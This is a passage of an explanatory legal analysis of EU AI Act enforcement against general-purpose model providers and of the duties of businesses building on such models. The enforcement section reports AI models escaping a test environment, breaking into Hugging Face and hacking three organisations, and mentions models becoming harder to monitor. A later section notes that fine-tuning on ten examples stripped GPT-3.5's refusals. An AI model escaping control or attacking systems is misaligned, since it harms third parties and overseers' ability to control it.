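The definition is more relative than circular, because one can compare a model with the current leaders. But this means an older model can, oddly, drop out of the definition when newer ones overtake it, even though it is still just as able to help somebody build a weapon. The worry about industrial policy is less persuasive, because the Commission must apply the Annex XIII criteria and a provider can challenge its decision before the EU courts.

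The Code reduces the uncertainty by naming four risks that every signatory must examine. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists those four plus threats to fundamental rights. A developer that covers all five has a reasonable basis for compliance, although a non-binding list cannot prevent a court from including other risks that it might later identify.

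### The AI Office's powers and staff

Until August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers' cooperation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes a year of implementation support and "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could compel providers to cooperate from 2 August.

The office can now demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers technical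 access to models, the choice of experts, and the provider's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A provider also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

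The AI Office has a small staff for this task. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. An earlier article by Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. Even so, a few dozen people have to check the work of companies that each employ thousands, so the office depends on what those companies tell it.

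### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test came from two incidents that became public just before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. That same day, Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was already talking to both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

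On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He considers the document's title, "Simple request for information", an understatement. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers.

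The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order, and mentioned restriction, withdrawal and recall as options in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

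On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

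Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the central legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act rely on that exemption, since both incidents happened in tests. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, a word that would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. Its guidelines also treat a provider's later versions of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so the exemption may not apply if the company was testing a new version of a model already on the market.

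The exemption only covers what happens before a model is placed on the market. Its wording therefore favours the companies if they had never released the model in any form, but the Commission has the stronger case if the model was already on the market. The outcome depends largely on which models escaped and when the companies first offered them in Europe.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

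## What the rules mean for businesses that build on a model

Most companies will never train a large model. They use GPT through a programming interface (API) or download Llama, and build a product on it. Their duties under the AI Act depend mostly on the product's purpose, and only rarely on the rules for models.

### The advice from Engelfriet's firm

The practical advice for these companies comes from ICTRecht and is unsigned, so it should be attributed to the firm rather than to Engelfriet. In its factsheet, ICTRecht warns that a company using someone else's AI tool can become a provider itself if it adapts the tool for a high-risk purpose or markets the model under its own brand. The factsheet's example is a personnel department that gives ChatGPT extensive prompts and data to make it screen CVs.

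The warning about high-risk uses is sound, but the one about branding is too broad. A firm that sells a GPT-based product under its own name has not developed the model or had it developed, so OpenAI remains the model's provider.

ICTRecht also offers *AI General Terms and Conditions*, a free set of clauses that companies can add to their existing terms, with one version for suppliers and one for customers. In the supplier version, the supplier promises only reasonable efforts to help the customer comply with the AI Act. The customer must check whether the output infringes anyone's rights, insure itself, and indemnify the supplier against third-party claims. In the customer version, the supplier warrants that the system complies with the law and that the customer can comply when using it, and provides any support needed for this free of charge.

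These are opening positions for a negotiation, and a company that builds on GPT has to negotiate with both OpenAI and its own customers. It will usually have to accept OpenAI's standard terms, while its customers may insist on the customer version. If it signs both, it will have given its customers warranties about the model that OpenAI never gave it.

### A chatbot for customers

Suppose the Utrecht firm with the hiring assistant starts with something simpler, a customer-service chatbot that runs on GPT through OpenAI's API, and sells it to web shops under its own brand. CMS uses nearly the same example and concludes that such a company is the provider of an AI system. The firm would also be the provider if it built the chatbot only for its own website, because the Act treats putting a system into service under one's own name like selling it.

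The firm's main duties are in Article 50. It must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. For images, ICTRecht points to Content Credentials, invisible codes that social networks can read. Marking a two-sentence chat reply is harder, because plain text cannot hold such a code and a statistical watermark needs a longer text. The firm may also depend on OpenAI, since a statistical watermark has to be added while the model generates the text.

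Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Whoever publishes AI-generated text to inform the public must label it visibly, unless a person has checked it. The provider must add a machine-readable mark even if the text has been checked. ICTRecht's factsheet says the marking requirement no longer applies once a person has checked the text, but this is true only of the visible label.

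Companies that build on a model are often unsure of their role under the Act. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a platform of GPT-4 chatbots under its own name. The company had only written prompts and connected the model to customers' documents, but it wondered whether this made it a model provider. It concluded that it was not one, and that its system was not high-risk because it had excluded high-risk uses in its policy and by technical means. It still decided to keep technical documentation of the platform, which its developers needed anyway.

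A second company in the same article, the Swiss firm Unique AI, builds AI agents for banks and insurers. It considers itself only a distributor for most clients, partly because it doesn't alter the underlying language model. That reasoning is doubtful. Unique AI is not a *model* provider if it leaves the model unaltered, but a company that adds its own functions and sells the result under its own name looks very much like a *system* provider.

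### Screening job applicants

The firm now uses the same GPT model to rank job applicants, and this new purpose makes the system high-risk. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. ICTRecht rightly says that a recruitment tool that sorts applications by CV relevance cannot rely on this exemption, because the sorting is a form of profiling. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify for it.

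Because the firm built the hiring assistant for this purpose, it is the provider under the ordinary definition. Article 25 is for companies that become providers of a high-risk system through what they do with someone else's. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the wording, which covers three situations:

- A company puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can assign the duties differently in this case.
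- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, so that it becomes high-risk.

ICTRecht's personnel department is in the third situation. So is a hospital that buys the Utrecht firm's customer-service chatbot and sets it up to rank nurses' applications. The case of a manager who pastes a single CV into ChatGPT and asks for an opinion is less clear. ICTRecht says only that an extensive set of prompts and data *can* make the department a provider. That caution is appropriate because the legal test is the purpose, not the amount of prompting. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle such cases.

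A provider of a high-risk system needs, among other things, risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which it can carry out itself for recruitment systems. The customer has duties too. ICTRecht explains that an ordinary company using AI to assess staff needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but not the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. A hospital probably needs both, because the fundamental rights assessment is also mandatory for private organisations that provide public services.

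These high-risk duties, including Article 25, apply from 2 December 2027. ICTRecht's factsheet still gives 2 August 2026, which was the date until the Digital Omnibus postponed it. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first harmonised standard for these rules, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

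A hiring assistant already on the market in December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. If it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. As a rule of thumb, ICTRecht suggests that a change is substantial if the market would see it as version 2.0 or 3.0, but not if it looks like 2.3. That works for conventional software but is risky for products built on a model. Replacing a GPT model with its successor may be quick and look like a minor update, but the assistant may then rank the same applicants quite differently.

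The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions about people, so the firm and its customers have rules to follow before 2027. ICTRecht also warns that adding a human reviewer often fails in practice, because reviewers lose concentration and start to accept whatever the system recommends. The reviewer needs the means to check a recommendation properly and the authority to overrule it, even regularly.

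### Fine-tuning Llama

For its third project, the firm downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it further on old customer conversations. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify which changes create a new model or who is then responsible. In guidelines meant to fill this gap, the European Commission treats the modifier as a model provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

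Llama's original training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line is at roughly 1.3 × 10^25. If the firm has 100 million tokens of conversations, say 200,000 chats of 500 tokens each, the usual formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/50,000 of the threshold. The firm would need more than five trillion tokens to cross it, a third of what Meta used to train the model. Hardly any ordinary business has that much text, and the Commission expects few modifiers to qualify currently.

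Sometimes a modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. The guidelines then replace it with the Act's or the Commission's own thresholds:

| Original model | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The substitute is usually stricter, because most models used more compute than the threshold for their category. The smallest Llama 3 model, for example, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A modifier who knows this figure can use up to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but one who doesn't is limited to about a seventh of that. Customers therefore have less room to modify a model when its maker keeps the compute figure secret, though the Utrecht firm would be far below either limit.

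The guidelines also address who counts as the modifier. With Llama, the firm has the model's parameters on its own servers and clearly makes the change itself. If it fine-tunes GPT through OpenAI's API, the parameters stay under OpenAI's control, and the Commission says this may be an important factor in deciding whether OpenAI or the firm is the modifier.

A business that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and summary of training content cover only the data it added. This relief is much less useful if the original model has systemic risk, as Llama 3.1 405B does. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the business must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

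#### Small changes with large effects

The compute test misses modifications that use little compute but can still make a model much more dangerous. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed harmful instructions it had been trained to refuse. Endal and colleagues make the same objection to the threshold, and add that downstream companies may find the compute hard to measure. They also find it unclear how a modifier can meet its duties now when the maker of an older model has until August 2027 to comply.

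In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg look at the kind of change instead of the resources it takes. According to Endal and colleagues' summary, they think that fine-tuning, distillation, changes to a model's core architecture and the removal of safeguards by changing its parameters can all be substantial modifications. Prompts, custom instructions and a connection to a company's documents usually are not, as long as they leave the model's risks and purpose unchanged. This test is closer to what matters for safety, but a small company would find it harder to apply than a numerical threshold.

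The Commission can reply that the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and that compute is only an indication of this. It could therefore treat someone who strips the safeguards from Llama 405B as a provider, however little compute that took. But the guidelines give no example of a modification that used little compute and counts as significant, so a company has little reason to expect this.

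The gap matters less than it seems for the Utrecht firm, because if it uses its version of Llama in the hiring assistant, it is responsible for the whole system, including the effects of its fine-tuning. The gap matters more when somebody publishes a modified model without building a product on it. In that case, the guidelines seem to leave the risk with the original maker. They hold those who make large changes responsible because the original maker cannot reasonably foresee such changes, which implies that it should foresee small ones.

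### A model withheld from Europe

The firm finally considers a model that its developer doesn't offer in the EU. When a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU and that company puts it into a product sold in the EU, the Commission normally regards the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including in systems meant for that market, the company that builds the product becomes the model's provider.

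This would be far worse for the firm than fine-tuning, because its duties would cover the whole model. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen and document design choices somebody else made. This would effectively prevent most small companies from using the model.

This rule fits badly with the Act's definition of a provider, since the firm had no part in developing the model. The guidelines justify the rule as a way to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. That is a sensible aim, but non-binding guidelines can't extend a legal definition, and a court might decide that such a model has no provider under the Act.

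Meta's licence for Llama 4 shows how hard the exception is to apply. Under the licence, Europeans get no rights to the model itself but can use products built on it, so an American company can build on Llama 4 and sell the result in the Netherlands. Because Meta allows this, it is hard to argue that the company has clearly excluded use on the EU market, and Meta probably remains the provider of the model in that product.

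The Utrecht firm has no licence to use Llama 4. If it used the model anyway, it would risk a claim from Meta as well as a dispute about which of them is the provider. Llama 3.1, a text model, does not have this restriction, so the firm can continue its fine-tuning project with that model.

### What to ask of a supplier

A company that builds on a general-purpose model is entitled to the information in Annex XII. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for open-source models without systemic risk. Companies can still struggle to get the information they are entitled to. The IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots, for example, had trouble making sure that OpenAI delivered the required documentation.

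Providers of high-risk systems can ask for more, because Article 25(4) requires them and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this covers and made a breach punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. So from December 2027 the Utrecht firm will need such an agreement with OpenAI for its hiring assistant.

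The hospital that turns a finished chatbot into a recruitment tool has a weaker position. The chatbot's maker must in principle give it documentation, explain known failures and allow it to test the system. But the maker has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use is enough, so a company should check the terms before it repurposes a product.

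A supply chain may involve many more parties than a model maker and a customer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. If the firm rents GPT through a cloud company and buys its document search from a third supplier, it has to find out which supplier can provide what it needs.

ICTRecht's customer terms are a useful checklist for the contract, although several clauses need changes when the product runs on someone else's model:

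- **New versions.** The supplier must announce a new version of a general-purpose system a number of days in advance, which the parties fill in themselves. The clause should also mention the underlying model, because a switch to another GPT version can change the results without any change to the supplier's own software.
- **Logs.** The supplier must log "all steps taken to arrive at a result" and keep the logs for at least six months. No supplier can do this literally for a large language model. A clause that lists the input, output, settings and model version is more realistic.
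- **Audits.** The customer may have the system audited every year at the supplier's expense, with access to the source code of closed-source AI software. The Utrecht firm can show its own code but not OpenAI's, so it shouldn't sign this clause unchanged.
- **Training data.** The supplier may use the customer's data only to train that customer's system. The supplier version has the customer warrant that the data contains no personal data, which can't be true of a collection of CVs.
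- **Continuity.** The system must remain available for a time if the supplier goes bankrupt. The clause doesn't cover the more likely problem that OpenAI retires the model on which the system runs.

### Complaining to the AI Office

If a model provider doesn't meet its duties, a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and explain which rules the complainant thinks the provider has broken and why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* also asks complainants to show that they qualify as downstream providers, and encourages them to attach supporting documents. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complainants sign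 a form and email it in any official EU language.

The Utrecht firm could use this channel if OpenAI's documentation did not cover the limits of its model. It would help the firm to have asked OpenAI in writing first and to explain which of its duties it cannot meet without the answer. The hospital cannot use the channel because it only uses the hiring assistant. Anyone can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about systems that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. A complaint about the hiring assistant itself should go to the national authority, because the Utrecht firm did not make the underlying model.

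Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision and gives the complainant no compensation. The AI Office has only a few dozen people to supervise every model provider, so it may take a long time to act. A company that needs the information to launch a product next month will do better with a contract that sets a delivery date and lets the company terminate if the supplier misses that date.
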